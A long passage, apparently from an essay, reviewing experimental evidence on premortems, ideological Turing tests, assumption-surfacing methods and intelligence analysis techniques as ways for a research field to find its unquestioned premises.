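Much of the research on dissent concerns groups choosing among options they are given. The students choosing a pilot, for example, had four candidates and knew that there was one best choice. Nobody asked them to consider whether the airline needed another pilot, or whether a list of ten attributes was a good way to judge one. A group can get better at choosing among options without questioning the assumptions those options share.

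Even when the stakes are high, assigned critics can leave a shared premise untested. In a 2024 article in Time, the finance scholar Alex Edmans describes how the committee that advised John F. Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis split into two teams, one for invading Cuba and one for a blockade. Each team wrote a paper, criticised the other's and revised its own. This was a good way to find flaws in either plan, but both teams were arguing for forceful action. Testing the premise that some kind of force was necessary would have required a third team assigned to defend restraint.

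Edmans also describes how finance conferences assign criticism of research. The organisers appoint a discussant for each paper, who reads it beforehand and tells the audience what is wrong with it. When Edmans was a doctoral student, his discussant said that a key ingredient of his study "makes no sense". The discussant then told a senior professor that the professor's own study might have mistaken a correlation for a cause.

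Discussants fall between the two kinds of critic in Nemeth's experiments. The organisers assign the job, but discussants can give their real opinions, and the profession rewards them with prestige and sometimes a prize. But the criticisms Edmans recalls were of particular studies, and each discussant came from the same profession as the paper's author. A discussant who accepts the field's premises has no particular reason to bring them up.

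Dialectical inquiry comes closer to what a field would need, because the second team has to contradict assumptions and then work out what follows. Chanin and Simko doubted that a company would find people willing to attack its plans by contradicting them completely. They suggested that each team argue for the other's recommendations, so that nobody has to defend their own territory. This still requires two teams with different plans. A small field could recruit the second team from a neighbouring discipline, and some people on that team might sincerely reject the premise.

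A dissenter may not have to be sincere to be useful. Lee and Yang went back through the measurements without first being convinced that parity failed. The students choosing a pilot spent less than two hours on average in the laboratory, with only a sheet of facts each, and the people in Chanin and Simko's longer experiment had only a business game to work with. An appointed critic with several months and a definite task, such as finding which results in a field would look different if a given premise were false, might accomplish much more than a devil's advocate in a laboratory.

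## Experiments on the premortem

In a premortem, the whole team looks for faults in a plan at once, whereas an appointed critic argues alone against colleagues who accept it. Experiments show fairly consistently that a premortem makes people less confident in a plan. There is less evidence that it improves decisions, and the usual version tends to reveal mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than faults in its premises.

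### How a team runs one

Klein designed the exercise for a team that has just heard the plan for a project. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes the team members independently write down every reason for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. The project manager reads out one reason, then each person in turn reads out a different one until all the reasons are recorded. Afterwards the manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

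The premortem relies on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. The leader says that the plan went wrong, so even people who like it have to explain why, whereas they could just say no if asked whether anything could go wrong.

The other mechanism claimed for the premortem is social. McKinsey Quarterly points out that a team is usually at its most harmonious when a project starts, so raising a problem can seem disloyal. Once the leader has declared the project a failure, anyone who names a weakness is doing what the leader asked. McDermott (2023) describes how Klein demonstrated this in a 2022 class. Klein gave the participants time to read the workshop agenda and asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events and explained them away.

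In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing to give military planners some advanced algorithms. During the premortem, a man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Making doubt safe to voice helped here because one person already had a doubt and another had the solution. When nobody doubts a premise, the premortem can help only through the first mechanism, by getting people to think of something new.

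### The 30% claim

The evidence most often cited for the premortem is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people who used prospective hindsight, imagining that an event had certainly happened, gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein misreported this finding when he wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

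Other writers have repeated the claim and sometimes changed it further. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly" but still describes a 30% increase in the ability to identify reasons. The Alliance for Decision Education says that people who imagine an event has already happened have a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes, which is a different claim.

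In the 1989 study, the certainty of the outcome mattered more than whether it was set in the past or the future. The leader of a premortem therefore needs to be firm that the project failed, but probably doesn't need an elaborate story about looking back from next year.

### Less confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins published one of the first direct tests in 2010. They asked 178 university students, in five conditions, to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. According to Collins, imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem, perhaps only because theirs had fallen furthest. But a team that fixes the faults it has thought of could also stop worrying about the rest.

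Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to imagine that their university had suffered a possible security breach and had given them five days to change their passwords. Some then imagined that the plan to change passwords had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Students who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than the others (p = 0.024), and the effect was large (d = 0.81).

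The students had little to fear from criticising either plan, so the drop in confidence probably came from assuming failure rather than from feeling safe to speak. In a second experiment by Keysor and colleagues, students who did the premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups. This fits the explanation, but the experiment had only 43 participants and could easily have missed a difference.

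Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. A team that lowers its estimate of a plan's chance of success from 80% to 60% has made its forecast more accurate if the true chance is 55%, but less accurate if it is 85%. *How managers can curb overconfidence*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, describes research which found that considering all the reasons one might be wrong can make a well-calibrated person underconfident. The article suggests asking instead, "What is it that I don't know?"

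The premortem could even make a team more confident. Psychologists have proposed that people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how easily they can think of reasons for it. Someone who struggles to list 12 ways to fail may feel safer than someone who quickly lists three. Researchers who share a premise may find it very hard to imagine how it could be false and take that difficulty as a sign that it is true.

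### Better reasons

The best evidence that a premortem improves the quality of people's reasons comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared premortems with brainstorming. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

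The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and recommended better changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the judges could also check whether teams had identified serious problems that the project's engineers had missed. The premortem teams did better on this measure too. This is the most encouraging result for finding shared premises, because the engineers presumably had blind spots in common.

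However, the experiment had only about 17 to 25 teams and did not isolate the effect of imagining failure. People who brainstorm aloud in a group tend to produce fewer distinct ideas than the same people working separately. A premortem starts with everyone writing alone, and that step might account for some or all of the advantage. A fairer comparison would have both sets of teams write alone first, with only one set assuming the project had failed.

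A much larger record comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility run for the US Department of Energy. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, by EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, covers 39 premortems in which teams identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Each session took about three hours. Facilitators told the team that the imagined failure was so bad that former colleagues would avoid eye contact in the street, then had people write in silence for up to 20 minutes.

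Of the 425 risks that later appeared in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. EFCOG concluded that the technique finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques. But there was no comparison group, and the premortems came first, so they had the first chance to find the obvious risks. The later reviews, which worked through each part of a project, added the remaining 26%, and about the same proportion of these were serious. The record also counts only the risks that people listed, not the problems that occurred.

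### Better decisions

Few experiments have followed a plan through to its result. *Premortem light* (2016) reports one that did, with 48 army cadets at Michigan Technological University (a later account gives 52). Small teams faced six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half, so the researchers could compare the two methods within each team.

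When the cadets used the premortem, they made better plans, committed fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach. They did not take longer overall, unlike the students who disagreed about which pilot to choose. This is good evidence that a premortem can help with a short practical task. But the cadets could see within minutes whether a plan had worked, whereas researchers may wait decades to learn whether a premise was true.

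*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) found no such benefit. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Depending on the study, they then imagined a bad, good or unspecified outcome and gave at least two reasons for it, or skipped this step. Everyone had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction.

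The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were no more likely to act. They also tended to blame their imagined failures on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort.

These studies are a poor test of Klein's full procedure because their participants were thinking about their own predictions and goals, whereas his method has a team examine a joint plan and then revise it. Even so, teams might make the same excuses. In a premortem Klein describes, on a billion-dollar environmental project, one executive attributed the imagined failure to interest waning when the chief executive retired, and another to a government agency revising its policies. Both are useful warnings, but neither person questioned whether the project was a good idea.

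### Changing the script to reach a premise

Telling a team to imagine that "the plan failed" mainly prompts its members to think about execution. Suppose they believe there is a 30% chance they will bungle the work and a 5% chance that a premise behind it is false. If either problem would sink the project and the two are independent, the chance of failure is 1 − (0.7 × 0.95), or 33.5%. Given failure, the chance that the premise was false is 0.05/0.335, or about 15%. The team will sensibly spend most of its time on the ways it might bungle the work, and anyone who is certain of the premise has no reason to mention it.

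The leader can change this by announcing instead that the team carried out the plan perfectly and the work still did not matter. Poor execution can no longer explain the result, so even people who were certain of the premises have to look for one that might be false.

Geneticists planning a study of candidate genes for depression could have used both versions. Told only that the study had failed, they might have said that too few patients enrolled or that the laboratory mixed up its samples. In the other version, they would be told that they had recruited everyone they planned to, measured every gene correctly and published on time, but that none of their findings had held up ten years later. They would then have had more reason to question their assumption about effect sizes.

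There is some evidence that the wording of the prompt matters. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a request to imagine the worst-case scenario, and people gave different kinds of reasons in response to the two prompts. The premortem produced more reasons in one experiment, but the number did not differ significantly in another.

Some existing premortem scripts come close to asking about premises. MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018) has a team imagine that an activity did not achieve its objective, and lists uncovering hidden assumptions among its aims. The team also has to say what success would look like, which helps because a plan can meet all its deadlines without achieving anything. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt that tells a language model to imagine that the consensus forecast on a question was badly wrong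 and asks, "What assumption turned out to be false?" The model has to answer twice, once supposing the consensus was too high and once supposing it was too low. A field could similarly run a premortem on its consensus instead of on a project.

In the new script, the leader should also say that outside conditions were favourable, since people could otherwise blame bad luck or an unhelpful government. Each person could then complete the sentence "It made no difference because it was not true that...", which would produce claims that others can deny and perhaps test. A premise about what is desirable would need another version, in which the plan succeeded and people regretted it. For example, participants might imagine that aligned AGI was built and people regretted it.

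Koller and Lovallo say that teams hold premortems after deciding to go ahead, to reduce risks and not to reopen the decision. A team that finds a false premise at that stage may have no way to act on it. Koller and Lovallo also advise against letting the chief executive or the project's champion run the session. Under Klein's procedure the project manager receives the list, and a manager has a reason to repair the plan instead of abandoning it. A research field has no project manager, so it would have to decide in advance who should respond to the list, perhaps a funder or conference organisers.

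Deciding whom to invite is also difficult. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about national security strategy, worried that a premortem could leak or that participants might use it to water down a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That makes it safer to speak, but members of a trusted group may well share the same premises, and outsiders cannot examine what they found. Savannah River's teams could add "wild card" members, experienced people with no direct connection to the project. A small field would probably benefit from including a few such people from other disciplines, even if participants spoke somewhat less candidly.

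No published experiment appears to have tested the premise-directed script. Researchers could test it on old plans whose premises later turned out to be false, much as Gallop used a historical torpedo project. They would randomly assign teams that did not know the outcome to one script or the other, have everyone write alone first, and count how many teams named the false premise. They should also include plans whose premises turned out to be true, to check whether the new script just makes people doubt every premise.

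## Experiments on the ideological Turing test

Unlike a premortem, in which people imagine how their own plan could fail, an ideological Turing test requires them to imagine how an opponent thinks, and people who hold the opposing view judge the result. Experimenters have found that people can often imitate the other side of a familiar political dispute well enough to pass. But passing shows less than it seems to, and the usual test can't reveal a premise that both sides accept.

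### A boast and a bet

The economist Paul Krugman told an interviewer that liberals like him could explain what conservatives think because they listened, but that conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, thought this was a good test but that Krugman was wrong about who would win. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, a 2011 article reposted on Bet On It, Caplan argues that getting an economics doctorate from Princeton requires learning the basic Keynesian arguments but not how conservatives differ from libertarians. He offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

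A libertarian blogger soon tried to write as a liberal. *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) reports that more readers thought the attempt failed than thought it succeeded. The readers were on their guard because they already knew the writer was a libertarian. In a proper test, the judges must not know who wrote what.

Robyn Dawes, David Singer and Frank Lemons ran a similar experiment in 1972, before the method had a name. They asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that the typical hawk and the typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements written for their own side. Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* quotes the results from a summary by Clark McCauley. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements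 written by doves, but also 11 of the 40 written by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by fellow doves. So the doves slightly exaggerated what hawks believed, and the hawks hardly exaggerated at all. Dawes and his colleagues suggested that people may find moderate views harder to take in, or may exaggerate an opponent's position because that makes it easier to dismiss.

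### Keeping score

Some experimenters score the test by having judges guess whether each statement is genuine. Others, as Dawes did, ask judges whether they agree with the statement.

The experimenter has to know how often judges would be right by chance. In Caplan's chat room, which has one pretender among six people, a reader who votes at random is right one time in six. If judges label single statements as real or fake, and half are fake, they would be right half the time by guessing.

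Suppose ten vegans each read 20 short statements in favour of veganism, ten by vegans and ten by people who eat meat. Between them they accept 70 of the 100 genuine statements they see and 60 of the 100 imitations. The 60% acceptance rate for imitations means little by itself, because a judge who believed everything would accept them all. The useful comparison is with the rate for genuine statements, which is ten percentage points higher. Overall, the judges correctly accept 70 genuine statements and reject 40 imitations, so they are right 110 times out of 200, or 55%.

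Even that gap is uncertain. If the judgments are independent, its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.067

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 points. The vegans may have been guessing, or they may have had a real ability to spot meat-eaters. This matters because a pass usually means that nobody detected a difference, and a small test can easily miss one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points, the experimenter would need about 350 judgments of each kind.

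Judges' agreement ratings have no chance level, so the experimenter needs a baseline, which is how strongly people agree with reasons from their own side.

### Vegans, vaccines and Brexit

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used agreement ratings to study three British controversies. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of each dispute, to write three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the position rated it at least as high as the average rating for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

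| Reasons given for | Average rating, genuine | Average rating, imitation | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being vegan | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Not being vegan | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Covid-19 vaccination | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Refusing vaccination | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Leaving the EU | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |
| Remaining in the EU | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |

The pass rates are hard to interpret because many genuine reasons must also fall below the average for genuine reasons. The average ratings are clearer. Imitations scored lower than genuine reasons for all six positions, but only by 0.03 to 0.75 of a point, and the gap was widest on vaccination.

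The baseline made a big difference for veganism. Brand and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that passed a reason only if the rater chose "agree" or "strongly agree". By that rule, vegans looked much worse at imitation than non-vegans, because only 32% of their reasons passed, compared with 71% for non-vegans. But the non-vegans who judged the vegans' imitations were lukewarm about reasons for not being vegan even when other non-vegans had written them.

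People who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass the test. This suggests that members of a field may not come to understand its critics just by encountering them, although the evidence is limited because people estimated for themselves how often they did these things.

People who passed the test thought better of their opponents. The difference was small for Brexit, where 41% of those who passed and 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. For veganism, 70% of those who passed and 44% of those who failed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, but the figures were 58% and 56% after taking the baseline into account. The results also can't show whether respect for opponents helps people understand them or understanding them leads to respect.

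### Democrats and Republicans

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues instead had readers guess whether political statements were sincere. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that they asked 902 Americans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and promised a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans each judged 16 statements and earned up to $4 for correct guesses.

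The readers did no better than chance, even on statements presented as coming from their own party. They called too many statements real and were no more accurate when they felt confident. Committed partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. Writers had little idea how convincing their own statements were.

This seems to contradict the 1972 result, but the judges in the two studies answered different questions. A hawk could reject a statement as too extreme and still believe that another hawk had written it. Both parties include extreme and moderate people, so a reader who only has to decide whether a statement is genuine will accept a good deal of exaggeration. The American writers could also earn money by sounding plausible, whereas Dawes's students had to work out what a typical opponent would accept.

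The British results support this explanation. Brand's team asked about agreement, as Dawes had, and also found that people preferred reasons from their own side by a modest margin. So people seem able to produce something an opponent might well say, but are a little worse at judging what most opponents would accept.

In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans paid people to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the American health insurance law. Their imitations of the other side tended to be less extreme than the genuine arguments, and participants had only a limited ability to imitate the other side or to spot imitations. People who knew more about politics described their own side better, but not their opponents' side.

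### What a pass shows

The experiments don't support the claim in LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests* that passing is a sign that someone understands the opposing ideology "on a deep level". One reader of the American study objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that writing a paragraph isn't very different. A person can learn which positions go with which party without knowing why people hold them.

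A good imitation of style may also be enough to pass. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a computer program, then say which was the person. When the language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it 73% of the time. Judges evidently expect a real person to sound a certain way, and a skilled imitator can meet that expectation better than a real person does.

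Someone who understands the arguments well can also fail because of style. The libertarian blogger blamed part of his failure on not using enough aggressive rhetoric. Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), expected questions about current events or political mood to expose him, since he was better at crafting opponents' arguments than at mimicking their emotions.

Brand's team dealt with this by rewriting every reason in the first person and cutting the insults. For example, a sneer about "idiots" who expect vaccines to make them magnetic became a plain statement of that fear. These edits make the test depend more on content, but they also hide some of the contempt that would have shown a writer was imitating the other side.

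The judges may be bad at telling genuine statements from fake ones. Mastroianni's colleague Kris Nichols trained a statistical model that sorted the American statements correctly about 70% of the time, so the two kinds did differ in some way that readers missed. But the model may have relied on word choices that have nothing to do with understanding. Having the judges explain their verdicts would be more useful, as Dawes's students did when they called a statement too extreme. The experimenter could then separate complaints about the argument from complaints about the tone.

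Longer statements and live questions would make bluffing harder. Mastroianni suggests both, but warns that real believers might also start to look suspicious in a 1,000-word statement or under questioning. Someone can still pass in conversation, as Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, did in 1978. He convinced members of the Ku Klux Klan over the telephone that he was a white supremacist, and the local chapter eventually tried to put him in charge.

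In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) paired students who agreed about an issue and had them debate it live in a 25-minute online chat. One student in each pair argued the opposite side, and other students judged who was pretending. Students who argued the opposite side moved towards it by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, and were still 0.50 points closer to it about two weeks later. By then, however, they had not moved significantly further than students who had argued for their own view. Everyone in the study began with a definite opinion, so some drift towards the middle was likely anyway.

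Students whom the judges found authentic changed their minds no more than the others. Gamba and colleagues suggest that preparing the case matters more than performing it well. If so, members of a field could learn something from the test even when they fail it. But they would have to prepare the case themselves, and they could now skip that work by having a language model write a passable imitation.

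### Writing as an outsider

Even a perfect ideological Turing test only measures how well each side knows the other's case. Suppose depression researchers in 2005 had split into those who thought the serotonin transporter gene acted directly and those who thought it mattered only under stress. Each camp could have imitated the other flawlessly, but neither would have had any reason to mention the assumption about effect sizes that both relied on. Likewise, people who disagree about AI risk might summarise each other's positions very well without mentioning that both sides expect AGI to be built.

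The fix is to have members of the field write as outsiders who reject the premise, and to have such outsiders judge the results. In the depression example, candidate-gene researchers would write as sceptical statistical geneticists, and some real sceptics would answer the same prompt. Other sceptics would read all the statements without names, guess which were genuine, say how far they agreed with each, and explain what made the rest seem like imitations.

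The most useful result would be the list of sceptics' reasons that the insiders left out, whatever the insiders' pass rate. If 12 of 20 sceptics wrote that the samples were far too small and only one of 20 insiders did, the field would know to examine its premise that the samples are large enough.

This still requires somebody to name the premise in advance. When nobody can, the organisers could use a more open prompt, such as "You are a well-informed outsider who thinks this field rests on a mistake. What is the mistake?" The outsiders' own answers might point to premises the organisers had missed. This method would not reveal a premise that the outsiders share.

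Nobody appears to have tried this version, and insiders may well find it harder than the political ones. Mastroianni thinks his writers did well partly because Americans hear about Democrats and Republicans all the time. Members of a small field learn the field's own case during their training and may seldom hear an outsider's. They could also fail just because they use the field's jargon, so an editor should remove it from every statement before the judges read it.

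Choosing the outsiders is the hardest part. Caplan admits that the test works less well for highly idiosyncratic views, and people who reject a field's premise may do so for many unrelated reasons. They may also not care much. The non-vegans in Britain were so lukewarm about their own side's reasons that an imitation needed only an average rating of "neither agree nor disagree" to match them. A field that recruited indifferent outsiders could pass just as easily and learn little, so it should recruit people who know the subject well and have decided that the premise is wrong.

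## Listing and rating assumptions in working teams

A team can also look for its premises directly by listing what its work depends on and questioning each item. Management scholars, intelligence agencies and philosophers have each devised a way to do this. Listing assumptions can reveal unstated ones, but there is little evidence that it helps teams reach better conclusions. When members rate their own assumptions, they are likely to mark the ones they all share as certain and spend their time on the others.

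### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing for organisations facing a complicated decision. The method builds on Mason's dialectical inquiry, so the business-case experiments on dialectical inquiry are probably its closest thing to a controlled test. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, the organisers first form groups of six to eight people. Members of each group should get on well, but the groups should differ as much as possible in knowledge and point of view.

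Each group then meets separately to list the assumptions behind its own view of the issue. Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis* gives a procedure for this. The group states an initial conclusion, such as a plan it favours, and lists everyone with a stake in it. For each stakeholder, the members ask what "would have to be true" for the conclusion to hold. They write each answer in the form that best supports the conclusion, however obvious or ridiculous it looks, and only later consider whether it is true.

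Suppose depression researchers in the 1990s had started from the conclusion "Testing the serotonin transporter gene in 300 people will show whether it affects depression." For that to be true, doctors must diagnose depression consistently, the gene must do something relevant in the brain, and any effect must be large enough to detect in 300 people. The team would notice the assumption about effect size mainly because the conclusion specifies a sample size. It would have been harder to notice with a vaguer conclusion, such as "Genetics will help us understand depression." Listing stakeholders would not have helped much either, because effect sizes don't depend on what patients, doctors or funders want. A research team would do better to ask what would have to be true of each of its samples, instruments and methods of analysis.

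The group next drops irrelevant assumptions by asking of each one whether it would matter much if the opposite were true. This question works well for shared premises because people can answer it without doubting them. A physicist in 1955 who was sure that parity held everywhere could still have agreed that the theta-tau puzzle would look very different if it didn't.

The members then place each remaining assumption on a grid. They judge its importance by how much the conclusion would weaken if the assumption were false.

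| | Fairly certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Most important | Build the plan on it | Investigate it first |
| Least important | Treat it as trivia | Set it aside, but watch it |

When the groups come together, a spokesperson from each group presents its grid, and the others may ask only clarifying questions until every group has finished. The participants then debate a combined list. Assumptions that everyone accepts become premises of the plan, and the participants try to reword the contentious ones. If they still can't agree on an assumption, they make it a subject for research.

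This works well for assumptions that divide the groups, but it would probably miss a premise they all hold. Every group would rate the premise important and certain, and nobody would contest it in the debate. If the depression researchers had been 60% sure that doctors diagnosed consistently and 95% sure that the effects were large enough, they would have investigated diagnosis first. Supporters of candidate genes did blame crude diagnoses for null results.

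Kilmann counts an assumption as certain if people are sure it is true or sure it is false. He says the biggest surprise comes when a group sees that its plan depends on something its members know to be false. But this method catches only the premises that people reject as soon as they see them in writing. To catch others, a team could note the evidence behind each certainty rating and whether it comes from the case at hand. Physicists who did this for parity conservation would have found good evidence from atomic spectra but none from beta decay.

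Kilmann ran a nine-hour workshop for 20 experts in organisational change. One group specialised in human resources, which they saw as matching people to jobs. Another specialised in the structure of departments, and a third in culture and trust. The groups' lists of stakeholders overlapped by about 95%, but they made very different assumptions about those stakeholders. Six representatives compared the lists and noticed that each group took for granted that the other two had already done their work. The human resources specialists, for example, assumed that the organisation already had a healthy culture and a sensible structure.

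No group was likely to notice this by itself. Each had begun from the conclusion that its own kind of change programme was the best way to improve an organisation. The representatives knew of many failed programmes and took the failures as a reason to combine all three approaches. In Kilmann's account, they did not ask whether such programmes work at all, and every specialty there needed to assume that they do. Kilmann is convinced that the workshop changed how the experts think, but admits he has no scientific results to support this.

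### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a shorter procedure. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends structured techniques to help analysts cope with incomplete information and the limits of the human mind, and the key assumptions check is among the most common. *Key Assumptions Check*, a short guide, has analysts write out their current line of analysis where everyone can see it and list every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to be valid. They then challenge each premise and refine the list. The guide suggests doing this at the start of a project, or when a group has worked on an issue long enough to have formed a strong mind-set. The second condition nearly always holds in a small field.

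IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* describes Beebe and Pherson's version of the check, which includes outsiders in the group and sorts assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. "Supported" is a better label than "certain" for a shared premise because members have to say what supports it.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, reviewed 63 intelligence documents and found structured techniques in 18. One of the 18 relied largely on a key assumptions check. Its analysts had identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence for and against it, noted gaps in their information, worked out what would follow if it was wrong, and considered whether it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix recorded how confident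 they were in each assumption, who dissented, and how much the conclusion depended on it. A research field could use this format almost unchanged.

The documents that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others. This difference was almost guaranteed, because the most common technique was to write alternative scenarios, each describing a different outcome. Analysts may also have chosen these techniques for subjects where several outcomes already seemed plausible. Artner and colleagues didn't check whether the documents proved accurate.

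The review by Artner and colleagues also suggests that a list of assumptions can easily become a formality. Many documents from the National Intelligence Council, which draws on the work of all the US intelligence agencies, listed key assumptions in an opening section but offered no alternative hypotheses. One council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge. They recommended weighing the evidence for and against it and working out what would follow if it was wrong.

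### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Researchers have tested a related technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, more rigorously, with discouraging results. The technique is meant to stop analysts from favouring evidence that confirms what they already believe. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst scores how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, then adds up only the negative scores. If hypothesis A scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B scores 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, the analyst prefers B, with a total of −1 against −2, even though most of the evidence strongly supports A.

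In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts to estimate the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts learned 12 facts about the man, such as which languages he spoke, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Half had just trained in analysis of competing hypotheses and had to use it, while the rest could work however they liked.

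The trained analysts were much better at judging which facts were useful, but their probability estimates were no more accurate. Their estimates were off by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.21 for the untrained analysts, and the difference was not statistically significant. Random guesses would have been off by 0.33.

The analysts' written work helps explain the result. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that only three of the 25 trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. If the 12 facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that the man came from the Conda tribe and an 8% chance that he came from the Acanda, the smallest tribe. An analyst who read the facts perfectly but treated the tribes as equally large would have ranked the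 Acanda first, at 36%. The technique gives no guidance on how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in, so analysts filling in the table could easily forget to consider this.

Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently, and only five relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the technique requires. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) reports that participants weighing criminal evidence did not seem to apply the method properly either.

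The fixed sequence of steps may be part of the trouble. In an online experiment with American graduates, those who used a flexible technique reasoned better than both those who followed a typical fixed sequence and those who had no technique. This is only modest evidence for flexibility, because the researchers were testing a tool of their own design and the participants were not professional analysts.

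The tribe puzzle could not have shown whether a key assumptions check works, because the analysts received all four hypotheses and all the evidence, so they had no hidden premise to find. Most of the untrained analysts also made their own tables or lists, so the experiment mainly compared an official structure with improvised ones. But it does show that people can follow a procedure, get better at one part of a task and still reach a conclusion that is no better, or even worse. A team could likewise become very good at rating the assumptions on its list and never notice that one is missing.

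Mandel and colleagues had more success with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the estimates of all 50 analysts, which cut the error by 61%. A field could do the same with its members' ratings, though averaging would not remove an error they all shared.

### The Toolbox dialogue

Biologists, philosophers and social scientists at the University of Idaho developed the Toolbox for research teams that span several disciplines. Such teams often stall because members don't mention premises that seem obvious in their own disciplines. Some social scientists, for instance, validate a finding by studying the same thing with several methods, while researchers in other fields consider replication essential.

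*Employing Philosophical Dialogue in Collaborative Science* (2007) describes the original version, in which the team received questions about its motivation, methods, standards of evidence, objectivity and values, and about whether researchers can understand a system by studying its parts. Members read some background philosophy, considered their own answers, and then met with a facilitator for a recorded discussion of one to two hours. In the later version, members score statements such as "Value-neutral scientific research is possible" before and after the discussion, so the organisers can compare the scores.

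The method can reveal premises about values hidden in technical choices. *Improving philosophical dialogue interventions to better resolve problematic value pluralism* (Laursen, Gonnerman and Crowley, 2021) describes two climate modellers, one most concerned about people alive today and the other about future generations. They may disagree about the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the model reduces the weight of future costs. At 5% a year, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $7,600 today. At 1%, it counts as about $370,000. If both modellers cared mostly about people alive today, they might enter 5% without ever discussing it.

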